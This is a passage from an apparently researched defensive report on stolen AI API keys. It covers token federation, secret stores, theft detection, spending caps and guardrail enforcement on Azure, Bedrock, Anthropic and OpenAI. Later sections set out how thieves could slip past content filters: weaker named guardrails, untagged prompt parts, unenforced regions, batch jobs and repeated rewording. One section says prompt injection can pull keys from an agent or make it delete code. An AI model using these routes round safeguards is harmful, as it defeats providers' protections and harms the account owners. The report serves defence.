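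Azure gives administrators the strongest control over fixed keys. Microsoft advises companies that use Entra ID to disable key authentication, which forces everyone in the organisation to sign in through Entra ID. A policy can apply this to a whole subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills a customer's resources. Disabling key authentication would have blocked the method Storm-2139 allegedly used to get into its victims' accounts.

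An Amazon customer can get a similar result, but only by writing the policies correctly. AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* warns that the keys work at two endpoints and that a customer has to block both. Customers also need to check the age limit, because a sample policy that AWS describes as allowing only short-lived keys lets a key last for 90 days. That is far better than no expiry, but it would give a thief plenty of time.

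The authentication documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI describes no setting that turns off fixed keys for a whole organisation, so customers have to find and delete the old keys themselves. If a program has both a fixed key and the settings for federation, Anthropic's client libraries use the fixed key. A chatbot with a leftover key would keep answering questions, and its developers might wrongly believe it had switched to short-lived tokens. Anthropic tells customers to check which credential is in use, remove the old key from every place that supplies it, and only then delete it.

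A company that uses an AI gateway may also be able to stop using fixed gateway keys in its applications. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, offers the same kind of token exchange on its business plans.

### A token and a key in the same log

Suppose the shop is halfway through switching to federation. At 09:00 on Monday its chatbot receives a token that lasts one hour. At 09:20 the program crashes and writes both the token and the old fixed key to a log. A thief reads the log at 09:20 on Tuesday.

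The token expired at 10:00 on Monday, more than 23 hours before the thief saw it. Even a token with Anthropic's maximum lifetime of 24 hours would have expired 20 minutes before then. The fixed key still works and will until someone at the shop revokes it.

A fixed key with an expiry date can give similar protection. Anthropic lets customers create keys that last three hours, and a thief who found one a day after it was created couldn't use it. But somebody would have to replace the key eight times a day, whereas a program using federation renews its own token. People who replace keys by hand are likely to choose 30 days, and a thief who found a 30-day key a day after it was created could use it for another four weeks.

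A faster thief who was watching the log at 09:20 on Monday could have used the token for 40 minutes. At about $125,000 an hour, the rate at which Jet Night's supplier ran up charges, that would have cost the shop about $83,000.

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L*, leaks at a random moment during its life, and reaches a thief after a delay *d*. The chance that it still works by then is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if the delay is longer than the lifetime. With a delay of 45 minutes, a 12-hour token has a 94% chance of still working, a one-hour token has a 25% chance, and a ten-minute token has no chance.

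Very short token lifetimes make the program more dependent on the token exchange. Anthropic's client library starts trying to renew a token two minutes before it expires and stops using the old token 30 seconds before. If the exchange is down for more than about 90 seconds once renewal begins, the chatbot would therefore stop, and a program with ten-minute tokens has to renew six times as often as one with hourly tokens. An hour seems a sensible default for most companies, because leaked keys often sit in logs and public code for days before anyone finds them. A company that fears intruders with live access to its logs has a reason to choose a shorter lifetime.

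### Thefts that expiry does not stop

An attacker who controls the running program doesn't need to steal a token, because the attacker's code can request a new identity token from the platform whenever the old access token expires. The platform identifies the program but can't detect who is controlling it. By default, Anthropic accepts most identity tokens only once, so a used token found in a log is useless, but an attacker who controls the program can still request a new one.

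Even then, federation has some value. Once the shop shuts down the infected program and the tokens expire, the intruder loses access, unless they have stolen something else. With a fixed key, the intruder could leave the machine and keep using the model from anywhere. The difference is especially large for build machines, which may run a job for only a few minutes. In Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack, malicious packages stole secrets from 6,943 machines. GitGuardian found that 59% of those machines were build machines.

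An attacker may also hold a long-lived credential that can create temporary ones. In the May 2026 case that CrowdStrike investigated, the intruder did this with a long-term key. Anthropic warns that federation offers much less protection if a fixed cloud credential can produce the identity tokens. If the shop's developers keep a downloaded key for the chatbot's Google account on a laptop, someone who steals the key can impersonate the chatbot and get a new token from Anthropic every hour. OpenAI tells customers on Google Cloud not to create or download such keys when they set up federation.

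Amazon's short-term keys have the same weakness. AWS says a customer can stop an identity from using these keys but can't stop it from generating them. A thief with a stolen Amazon identity could therefore generate a new 12-hour key twice a day and use it unless the customer had blocked such use.

A stolen short-lived token works like any other bearer credential until it expires. During that time, limiting what it can do helps more than shortening its life. By default, Anthropic's tokens have permissions as broad as an ordinary API key's, so they expire sooner but can do just as much until then. OpenAI lets customers attach narrower permissions to each rule.

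### Tokens bound to a private key

A provider can make a copied token useless by binding it to a cryptographic key that the client holds. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. The provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the client has to prove that it has the private key. It can do this by signing details of the request, a method called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), or by using the private key when setting up the encrypted connection.

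If a bound token from the shop's chatbot ended up in a log, a thief who read it five minutes later still couldn't use it. Any signature in the log would cover only one request.

OpenAI's documentation states that its access tokens do not have this protection, though one of its options comes close. A program can identify itself with a certificate, a file that ties a public key to a name, and must then present both an accepted certificate and the token with each request to the model. OpenAI should then reject requests from a stranger who copied only the token. But it verifies the token and the certificate independently, so they don't have to belong to the same program. If the shop's stock-control program had its own accepted certificate, an intruder who controlled that program might be able to use a token stolen from the chatbot. Binding the token to the chatbot's certificate would prevent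 this.

Binding a token to a private key doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program, since the intruder can have the program sign requests. It also doesn't help if the private key is in an ordinary file next to the token, because malware can copy both. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, though an intruder on the machine may still be able to use it there. Someone who steals a long-lived identity may not need the original private key, because they could request a new token bound to their own key.

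Amazon has long offered something close to this protection, because programs that use its ordinary access keys sign each request with the secret instead of sending it. Bedrock API keys are simpler to use, but the program sends them with every request, so a log of whole requests can expose them. A company that switches from signed requests to Bedrock keys loses some protection, particularly if it chooses long-term keys, which AWS recommends only for exploration.

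### Storing the keys that remain

Most companies will still have some long-lived keys. OpenAI's federated tokens can't call its Admin API, which manages a customer's organisation, so programs that do this work need a long-lived admin key. OpenAI tells customers to keep that key in a secret store. It deserves the most careful storage of all because the Admin API can also change which outside platforms the organisation trusts, so a thief could probably use the key to give their own program access.

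A secret store encrypts keys and gives each program only the ones it needs. The program usually signs in with its cloud identity, so it doesn't need another password. The store can record which program read which key, and staff can replace a key there without editing any code.

These advantages depend on the store holding the only lasting copy. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, GitGuardian found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of old builds. If a developer moves a secret from the code into a store, seven other copies may remain.

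People also copy keys out of the store. About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025 happened entirely outside code, in chat programs, support tickets and shared documents. Only 4% involved both code and these tools. GitGuardian takes the small overlap as a sign that many companies use a secret store to keep keys out of their code and then paste them into messages. That is plausible, especially when several people are trying to fix an outage, but the figures don't show whether the pasted keys came from a store.

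A secrets store, like a gateway, keeps many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues note that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets in 2024 and advised them to replace their credentials. Hugging Face's disclosure didn't establish that the intruder had taken or used every secret.

Applications that call a provider directly need separate keys for the same reason as applications behind a gateway. If the shop's twenty applications share one key, staff have to replace it in twenty places after a leak, and may put this off for fear of breaking something. For federation, OpenAI similarly recommends a separate identity for each application and for test systems.

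Keys should also have an owner. Anthropic used to issue all keys to a workspace, which groups a customer's projects, and these keys keep working after the person who created them has left the company. It now recommends keys that belong to a user or a service account and stop working when the customer removes that user or account. A former contractor's personal key would stop working as soon as the shop removed the contractor from its organisation, even if nobody remembered that the key existed. For shared programs, Anthropic recommends a service account, because a chatbot that used a personal key would break when the key's owner left.

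### Keeping keys away from an AI agent

An AI agent often needs to use other services, such as GitHub or a customer database. The simplest way to give it access is to paste a key into the conversation or the system prompt. The key then becomes part of the agent's context, the text the model reads before deciding what to do next.

Kenney and colleagues describe how one pasted key can spread. The agent's software may save it in the conversation history, in logs and in a memory the agent consults later, and the model may write it into code or an error message. An attacker can then try to extract the key by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Kenney and colleagues argue that a company can't rely on a model to follow an instruction never to reveal the key.

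Keeping the key from the model entirely is safer. In what Kenney and colleagues call vault-mediated execution, the agent chooses a named connection, for example to GitHub, and writes its request without a credential. Separate software adds the credential as the request leaves, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection. A hidden instruction to send the GitHub key to an attacker's website would fail because the agent doesn't have the key and the software won't add it to a request to that site.

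Kenney and colleagues all work for Corvic AI, which sells a product built this way. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the isolated environment where the product runs an agent's code. Each experiment had access to one connection, which led to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in the first and to GitHub in the second.

The team wrote down the expected result of each test in advance. Some tests searched for a key in places where a program might find one, and others checked whether the credential went only to the right address.

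| What the team tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Request to GitHub through the GitHub connection | GitHub recognised the account, although the agent's code had supplied no credential |
| Search of environment variables and 12 common storage locations | No credential found |
| Requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Request to OpenAI's API, which neither connection covered | OpenAI reported that the credential was missing |
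| Requests for the machine's own cloud identity | No answer within six seconds |
| Request to FRED through the FRED connection | FRED rejected it because the key was not where it expected |

Kenney and colleagues report that all 16 of their security tests gave the expected result. The failed FRED request doesn't seem to count against that score, because they judged whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. Someone had configured the connection to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it elsewhere in the request. The mistake exposed nothing, though an agent that needed the data would have been unable to get it.

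The failure also weakens the first experiment as evidence. Finding no key at the wrong address is convincing only if the key is shown to have reached the right one, and only the GitHub experiment showed that. The main result therefore rests on one working connection, tested by the vendor's own staff. They did not test what happens when a website redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls the registered service. They also ran fixed tests rather than trying to trick a model with prompt injection, which they name as the most valuable next step.

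The design can't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. If the GitHub connection allows the agent to delete code, the agent might follow a hidden instruction to do so without ever seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a pasted key fell from 25 to 4, but that for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They recommend giving each connection the fewest permissions it needs, checking each action with ordinary software outside the model, and asking a person to approve deletions, payments and other serious actions.

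Some companies can avoid storing a key for the agent. Anthropic lets Claude identify itself to a customer's systems with a short-lived signed token. This reverses the direction of workload identity federation. The customer's system checks that the token belongs to its own organisation and determines what the agent may do.

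## Detecting stolen use, limiting its cost and revoking access

A company that stores its API keys carefully can still have one stolen, and the provider will bill the company for the thief's requests until someone stops them. Shivam reports CrowdStrike's view that individual API calls can appear legitimate, but that their speed, frequency and context together reveal the intruder.

### Telling a thief from the owner

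| Change | Why it may point to a thief | Why it can miss one |
|---|---|---|
| New network or region | The shop's chatbot always calls from the same few servers | The thief may send requests from inside the victim's own cloud |
| A model the company has never used | Resellers' customers want many different models | The company may already use the model the thief wants |
| New keys, permissions or services | A chatbot answering questions changes none of these | A thief with only a model key doesn't change them either |
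| Changed logging settings | Staff rarely have a reason to switch logging off | The thief may choose accounts that never logged prompts |
| Unusual volume | Resale can multiply a company's normal use | Test requests are tiny, and resellers spread their traffic |
| A different kind of prompt | The shop's customers ask about parcels, not malware | A software company's own prompts may resemble the thief's, and someone has to store the text to compare it |

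An intruder with a cloud identity can easily defeat a check on network addresses. In the Mandiant case where the intruder switched on Gemini Enterprise, @IT reports that the intruder also installed gateway software in the victim's cloud and changed the firewall so outsiders could reach it. Requests passing through that gateway would probably have come from the victim's own network. Help Net Security describes another intruder who registered a web address that looked like the address of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's model access to a reseller. Someone skimming a log could easily mistake it for a real internal address.

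Use of a new model is by itself only weak evidence of stolen access, because honest developers try new models too. According to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, thieves had stolen access to DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release in January 2025. Many employees were presumably trying it legitimately that week.

Changes to accounts and settings are more useful to monitor, because they are rare and often come before the expensive requests. Mandiant's advice to defenders starts with watching for them. A company that doesn't use AI models could set an alert for when anyone switches one on, and might catch the theft before it costs anything.

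Detection still depends on someone reading the alerts. Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the October attacker tried to blend in by using several engineers' accounts to make normal-looking proposals and approvals. When that failed on one tightly restricted repository, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions, which was much more conspicuous. LiteLLM apparently didn't notice in time to stop the malicious release.

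Alarms based on request volume mostly catch careless thieves. Dark Reading reports that Sysdig found one reverse proxy with 55 DeepSeek keys as well as keys for other AI services. It also reports that the operators of such proxies spread requests thinly to avoid raising alarms. If a proxy spread 5,500 requests an hour evenly across 55 keys, each key would carry 100. A company that owned one of those keys and normally sent 10,000 requests an hour would see its volume rise by 1%.

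The shop can find smaller thefts by comparing its own count of requests with the provider's, which also includes direct calls made with a stolen key. If the shop logged 9,840 requests on Monday and the provider counted 10,310 for the same key, the shop needs to explain the other 470. They might be automatic retries that the chatbot didn't log, or they might come from another program that shares the key. The comparison therefore works best when each application has its own key. It would not reveal an intruder who controls the chatbot's server, because the intruder's requests could appear in both counts.

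### The most a theft can cost

Let *C* be the amount left under a hard spending cap, *r* the highest rate at which the thief can spend, and *t* the time until every credential the thief can use stops working. The loss *L* is at most the smaller of two amounts:

*L* ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *t*)

The table applies this to a thief who spends $125,000 an hour, as Jet Night's supplier did, and to a much slower one.

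| Protection | Loss at $125,000 an hour | Loss at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Staff revoke the key after ten minutes | $20,833 | $8 |
| A billing alert arrives after one day and staff revoke the key at once | $3,000,000 | $1,200 |
| A hard cap of $5,000, with no other response | $5,000, after 2 minutes 24 seconds | $5,000, after just over four days |

The $3 million is an upper limit, and the account's quota would probably stop many thieves before they reached it. The cap works better against a fast thief than even a very quick response, but it is the worst of the three against a slow thief because it does nothing until the thief has spent the full $5,000. A company therefore needs both a cap and a way to detect small thefts.

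A rate limit reduces *r*. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes rate limits, which control how quickly a customer can use the API, from monthly spending controls. If the shop's chatbot never costs more than $20 an hour, capping its use at about $100 an hour would leave room for a busy day and reduce the most the shop could lose in a day to about $2,400. An intruder who can create new accounts may still get around the limit.

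Most of these figures assume that the company and the provider know what the thief has spent. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Dark Reading about a man whose Amazon cloud bill was usually $2 a month. He woke to find it had reached $730 in two or three hours. He noticed only because he had switched on cost alerts, which Amazon left off by default. He shut the account almost immediately, but Morin estimated that charges Amazon had not yet reported brought the total to between $10,000 and $20,000 for about half a day of use. That averages roughly $830 to $1,670 an hour. At that rate, the $730 he saw represented less than an hour of use. Amazon eventually covered the bill.

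Late data can weaken a cap too, if the provider enforces it with the same delayed totals. With a delay of *d*, a thief can overshoot the cap by as much as *r* × *d*:

*L* ≤ min(*C* + *r* × *d*, *r* × *t*)

At $125,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay would raise the most a thief could spend under a $5,000 cap to $25,833.

A monthly cap also resets each month. A thief who used up the shop's $5,000 an hour before midnight on 31 October could spend another $5,000 in November, and one who went unnoticed for five months could spend $25,000.

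### Alerts, hard caps and the outages they cause

A spending alert notifies the customer but lets requests continue, while a hard cap makes the provider reject further requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both, and customers can set a monthly cap for a whole organisation or for one project.

OpenAI's controls have changed over time, so a budget that a customer set years ago may not act as a cap. Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed a project limit in May 2024 because OpenAI promised to reject requests above it. A later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI describing the monthly budget as a soft threshold that did not interrupt requests. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer claims that a project reached $1,800 on a $1,000 cap, and others disagree about whether the caps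 had worked before. None of these users' claims has independent confirmation.

A customer of any provider can find out whether a spending limit blocks requests by setting a very low one on a test project and checking whether requests stop. Prepaid credit can also work as a cap. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, an organisation that has run out of prepaid credit gets an error, so a thief could spend only the balance, as long as the account doesn't refill automatically.

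When a thief uses up the shop's spending cap, the shop's own chatbot stops too. At OpenAI, service resumes when the customer raises or removes the cap, or when a new month begins. The error has the same HTTP status code as the one for sending requests too quickly, although OpenAI adds a more specific error code. A developer who checks only the status code might mistake the theft for heavy customer traffic. Raising the cap before checking whether the key was stolen lets the thief spend more.

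A cap also gives an attacker an easy way to take the chatbot offline. An attacker running up charges of $125,000 an hour would use up a $5,000 cap in less than three minutes. Separate caps for each project confine the outage to one application. For most shops, an offline chatbot costs much less than an unlimited bill. A company whose whole product depends on the model might reasonably choose a higher cap, a strict rate limit and someone on call at night.

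### What to do after a theft

The shop should start with the steps that stop the spending:

1. Revoke the stolen credential at the provider. If nobody knows which key the thief has, revoke every key that could have made the requests.
2. Find whatever the intruder added, including keys, accounts, permissions, firewall rules and running programs. TechRadar describes an intruder in Google's report who left behind a program that asked a model what to do and then ran commands on the victim's system. Replacing an API key would not remove it.
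3. Copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach. These include the provider's records of requests, account changes and charges, which the provider may keep only for a limited time.
4. Check whether the intruder read company data, especially if they had a cloud identity.
5. Restore the service with new credentials, and only then raise any cap that the thief has used up.

One person can start copying the logs while another revokes the key, but revocation shouldn't wait for the copy to finish, because each minute of delay costs about $2,083 at Jet Night's rate.

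The company has to complete step 2 before it relies on its new credentials. Aqua Security, whose Trivy scanner spread the March malware, began replacing its credentials after an earlier theft in February. Trend Micro quotes Aqua as later admitting that the replacement "wasn't atomic" (it did not happen all at once) and that the attackers may have seen the new tokens. An intruder who still has one credential that can read the secret store may also steal every replacement key put there, so the company should cut off access to the store before adding new keys.

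LiteLLM learned of the malicious release in October shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication, when it was not yet 6 a.m. in California. The container images stayed up 57 minutes longer than PyPI's copies because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. If a thief were spending at Jet Night's rate, those 57 minutes would cost nearly $119,000. To avoid such delays, at least two people in different time zones should be able to revoke a company's model keys.

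LiteLLM then treated all its credentials as stolen. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe, and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. This interrupted everyone's work, but LiteLLM didn't have to guess which tokens the attacker had copied. On other internal systems, the attacker had mainly looked for keys to AI models.

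Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker tested stolen Amazon credentials four and a half hours after the upload. A company that had installed the release and heard about the attack when PyPI withdrew it would therefore have had less than three hours to replace its own credentials.

### Keys that still worked five months later

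TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM in March 2026 still worked when Kevin Beaumont tested them in August, although the affected company insisted it had replaced them. Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), a Russian account of the same test, adds that Beaumont called the company one of the largest technology companies in the United States and found that nearly all the secrets it had supposedly changed still worked.

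This is one researcher's report about one unnamed company, and no count of the keys has been published. It can't show how many of the roughly 2,500 organisations linked to the stolen files made the same mistake. But a company of that size presumably has a large security team, and it seems to have believed the work was done.

Staff can easily replace a key without revoking it. They create a new key, put it in the application's settings and see that everything works. menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out that the old key remains usable until someone revokes it at the provider. The application gives no sign of this, because it no longer uses the old key. The shop can check by sending one request with the old key, which the provider should reject.

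Staff may also wrongly assume that removing the source of a leak ends the danger. In ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK warns that removing the malicious software doesn't invalidate credentials the attackers have already copied. LiteLLM knew this and flagged its exposed keys in May, but still missed the master key. A task to replace several keys should stay open until someone has tested each old key to confirm that it no longer works.

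Other companies don't know they have anything to revoke. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock is using the March archive to warn victims but can't warn the owners of keys it couldn't trace. The person who receives a warning may also do nothing, as happened with xAI's first leaked key. Teams may also put off revoking a key that several applications share.

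### What only the provider can do

The provider that issued a key can tell which account it belongs to, even if the file doesn't name a company. If researchers sent providers the unidentified AI keys from the March archive, the providers could revoke the keys or contact their owners.

A provider can also block a published key without waiting for the customer. In the xAI case, GitGuardian could only warn the employee. In Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*, Google says it has measures to detect and block leaked keys when someone tries to use them to access its Gemini API. Google doesn't say there how quickly it does this or how many keys it misses. Automatic blocking may break a customer's application without warning, but a published key is so likely to attract thieves that blocking it is usually worth the outage. Scanning public code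 would not find keys stolen from private machines, such as many of those in the March archive.

Providers can compare activity across accounts, which customers can't. Each of the 55 companies or people whose DeepSeek keys were in the proxy Sysdig described might have seen only a small rise in use. DeepSeek could have seen 55 accounts receiving requests from the same server, unless the proxy's operator used a different network address for each key. Microsoft similarly linked stolen keys from several customers to one group in the Storm-2139 case. A shared address doesn't prove theft, because a legitimate gateway service may also send many customers' requests from the same servers. Each provider also sees only its own part of a proxy's traffic, so resellers who use several providers are harder to recognise.

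Comparing prompts could catch operators who change addresses. If the same unusual role-play instructions appeared in requests from 55 unrelated companies, a provider would have good reason to suspect resale. But the provider would have to store or at least analyse the text, which might include medical questions, unpublished code or passwords. Any stored text would also be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider's systems.

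A provider could reduce this loss of privacy by keeping only fingerprints of the prompts, like the key fingerprints in the shop's log. Identical instructions would still match and would be hard to read, but a reseller could avoid a match by changing one word for each key. Network addresses, times and choices of model reveal much less about what people write, so a provider could compare those first and keep the text only for accounts that already look suspicious, though it would lose some evidence from before the suspicion began. This is probably the better choice for customers who send medical records or legal papers.

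## Guardrails that a stolen key does not remove

Until someone revokes a stolen key, only the checks that the thief's requests pass through limit what the thief can get from the model. The shop can't force direct calls through its chatbot's server, but it can enforce some of its rules at the endpoint, which every request must reach.

### Six routes to a model

In every row of the table except the last, the shop's chatbot sends its requests through an AI gateway, which has its own filter, to a model hosted by a cloud provider. In the last row, the shop runs the model server itself. Account monitoring means the provider's search for patterns of abuse and the shop's own usage records.

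| Route | Application guardrail | Gateway filter | Provider-side filter | Model refusal | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Stolen model key | Absent | Absent | Applies at the shop's settings | Applies | Applies, but points to the shop |
| Stolen cloud administrator identity | Absent | Absent | The thief may loosen it | Applies, but the thief may choose another model | The thief may switch off the shop's records |
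| Compromised gateway | Absent for the attacker's own requests | The attacker may switch it off | Applies at the shop's settings | Applies | Applies, but points to the shop |
| Direct use of the back end | Only the server's rules apply | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies, but the traffic comes from the shop's server |
| Open self-hosted server | Absent | Absent, unless the owner forces traffic through one | Absent | Applies, unless a stranger installs an altered model | Only the owner's records, if any |

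A thief with the key to the provider's API can bypass the application and the gateway. The provider's filter and monitoring still cover the thief's requests, but any warning goes to the shop.

A thief with an administrator's identity may also be able to weaken the provider's checks by relaxing the filter or setting up a different model. Refusals come from each model's own training, so the thief could get around them by using a model that refuses less. The thief may also be able to delete the shop's logs, though probably not the provider's own abuse records.

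An attacker who controls the gateway can send requests without going through the chatbot, and can change a customer's question after the chatbot has checked it. The provider-side filter still applies, because a gateway normally needs permission only to call models. If the shop has also let the gateway manage its cloud account, the attacker can do as much as with a stolen administrator identity.

An outsider who sends requests directly to the chatbot's back end bypasses only the rules in the web page. The requests still take the normal route from the shop's server onwards. The provider will find them hard to notice because they come from the usual server with the usual credential.

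An open self-hosted server has no provider to filter or monitor its traffic. The model's own refusals still apply on most access routes, but thieves can keep retrying at someone else's expense. The provider-side filter is therefore the most useful guardrail to strengthen against a stolen model key.

### When two filters miss the same request

Suppose the gateway's filter and the provider's filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, a harmful request has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of passing both.

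A thief with the provider's key faces only the provider's filter, so the share of requests that gets through returns to 10%, or 1,000 requests. A third filter in the chatbot would lower that share to 0.1% for ordinary customers but leave it at 10% for the thief. An extra layer protects the shop only against people whose requests reach it, and one theft can bypass several layers at once.

Real filters also tend to make the same mistakes. If each filter misses a share *p* of harmful requests and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that passes both is

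*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation *ρ* | Harmful requests that pass both filters, for *p* = 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter misses 55% of the requests that the first one missed. It therefore cuts the share that gets through by 4.5 percentage points, half the 9 points that multiplying the two filters' miss rates would suggest.

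Shared training data is one likely reason for two filters to miss the same text. Microsoft says in its complaint that it trained and tested Azure's main text filters specifically on eight languages, though they can work in others. If the shop's own filter covers the same eight, both may do badly in other languages. Running the same company's classifier at both the gateway and the endpoint would add even less protection. A limit on answer length, enforced in ordinary software, is a cruder check, but its mistakes are largely unrelated to those of a text classifier.

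Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a filter. If someone rewords a request ten times and each version has an independent chance of getting through, at least one succeeds about 10% of the time when the filter's miss rate is 1%, and about 65% of the time when it is 10%. Storm-2139's users allegedly did better than random rewording because they used the filter's responses to choose their next attempt.

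### Azure: one setting replaces another

Microsoft's default settings on Azure filter harmful content by severity and detect jailbreak attempts in prompts. Customers can adjust the severity thresholds themselves but need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft says it isn't currently possible to become one. The number of companies with unfiltered access should therefore be limited, although Microsoft doesn't publish it.

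These rules protect against a thief who has only an API key, with one exception. Microsoft lets API users specify one of the customer's own guardrails in an individual request, and that guardrail then replaces the one attached to the deployment. Microsoft's example uses an ordinary API key. If the shop had created a looser guardrail for testing and left it in the same Azure resource as the chatbot, a thief who learned the guardrail's name could apply it to requests to the chatbot's deployment.

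The thief couldn't create a new guardrail with that key, because configuring one requires an administrative role. The shop can keep the thief from choosing a weaker existing guardrail by deleting those it no longer uses and running tests in a separate resource. For requests that contain images, Azure doesn't let the caller choose a guardrail and applies the default one.

In Azure, a guardrail set on an agent also overrides the one set on its model, so a strict filter on the model does nothing for an agent with a loose filter. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's.

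The threshold names are easy to confuse, and Microsoft's overview describes them backwards. It calls the low threshold the least restrictive, but that setting is the strictest because it flags content of low severity and above. The high threshold, which the overview calls the most restrictive, flags only the most severe content. A customer who followed these descriptions could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

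Azure also completes requests without filtering if its filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error indicating this. The shop's chatbot could check for the error and withhold the answer, but a thief's program would display the answer anyway.

Microsoft doesn't say on that page how often this happens. Blocking every unchecked answer would be safer, but it would turn each filter failure into an outage for the customer. An online shop might accept unchecked answers about parcels during a ten-minute filter failure, but a company that offers homework help to children probably shouldn't, and would need its application to block them. A thief who bypasses the application also bypasses that block, so Microsoft would have to offer it as a setting at the endpoint.

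### Bedrock: permission to call a model only with a guardrail

Amazon Bedrock customers can require requests to use a specific filter, which Bedrock calls a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced this option in March 2025. The customer names the guardrail in an access policy, and Bedrock rejects any request under that policy that doesn't use it. A thief who steals the chatbot's identity therefore has to use its guardrail too.

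The customer has to add the condition that requires a guardrail to its access policies. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated check for policies that lack this condition, and warns that callers can otherwise bypass the guardrail. Datadog sells the monitoring service that runs the check, but the warning follows from the design, because a thief can leave out the guardrail if using it is up to the caller.

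A newer option applies guardrails regardless of the caller. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a company can now choose a guardrail in its central management account and have Bedrock apply it to every model call in the accounts the company selects. Individual accounts and applications can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock enforces all of them together.

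AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that when two guardrails cover the same thing, Bedrock applies the stricter control. If the company's guardrail blocks violent content and a team's guardrail allows it, Bedrock blocks it. On Azure, a looser setting on a request or an agent would replace the stricter one. Bedrock's rule protects better against stolen credentials, because a thief who adds a guardrail can only make the filtering stricter.

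That AWS page is a January 2026 draft for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud and still describes the feature as a preview, so some details may have changed. It describes three further protections. A company using the feature enforces a numbered version of the guardrail, which the accounts below it can't alter. Bedrock by default blocks deletion of a guardrail that is in use this way. If a model doesn't support guardrails, the request fails instead of going through unchecked.

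Several gaps remain, mostly in how customers configure these controls:

| Gap | What a thief might do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A sample rule for whole organisations requires some guardrail, but not a particular one | Create a nearly empty guardrail and use that | Name the guardrail and its version in each account's policy |
| The same sample names the permissions for direct calls, but not the one for batch jobs | Submit prompts as a batch | Deny batch jobs to identities that don't need them |
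| A caller can mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check | Leave the harmful part unmarked | Set enforcement to ignore the marks |
| Customers set up enforcement separately in each region | Call the model in a region without it | Cover every region, or block the unused ones |
| A customer can limit enforcement to particular models | Call a model outside the limit | Leave the setting empty, which covers all models |

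The sample rule comes from AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, which explains that AWS deliberately kept it broad so that it could apply to many accounts at once. That is sensible as long as someone adds the narrower rule. The thief would also need either permission to create a guardrail or an existing weak one.

According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the marks let a developer check some parts of the input and skip others. A shop, for example, might check the customer's message without paying to check its own system prompt each time. But a thief writes the whole request, so they can choose what to mark. AWS advises customers to ignore the marks if they want to prevent this, yet its sample organisation policy uses the setting "honor", which accepts them. A customer who copied the sample unchanged would still let a thief choose which parts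 of the input are checked.

According to AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailInferenceInputConfiguration*, account-wide enforcement covers every model unless the customer supplies settings for particular ones. This default is safe because it also covers any model a thief switches on later.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own filters

Anthropic and OpenAI also run filters on their own systems, so a thief with a customer's key can't skip them. The best-documented filters check for a narrow range of dangerous help, such as instructions for biological or chemical weapons.

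Anthropic calls its design constitutional classifiers. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses models to generate many examples of each, and trains classifiers on the examples. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

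A successor paper from January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a system that uses less compute. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The system also evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, since an answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

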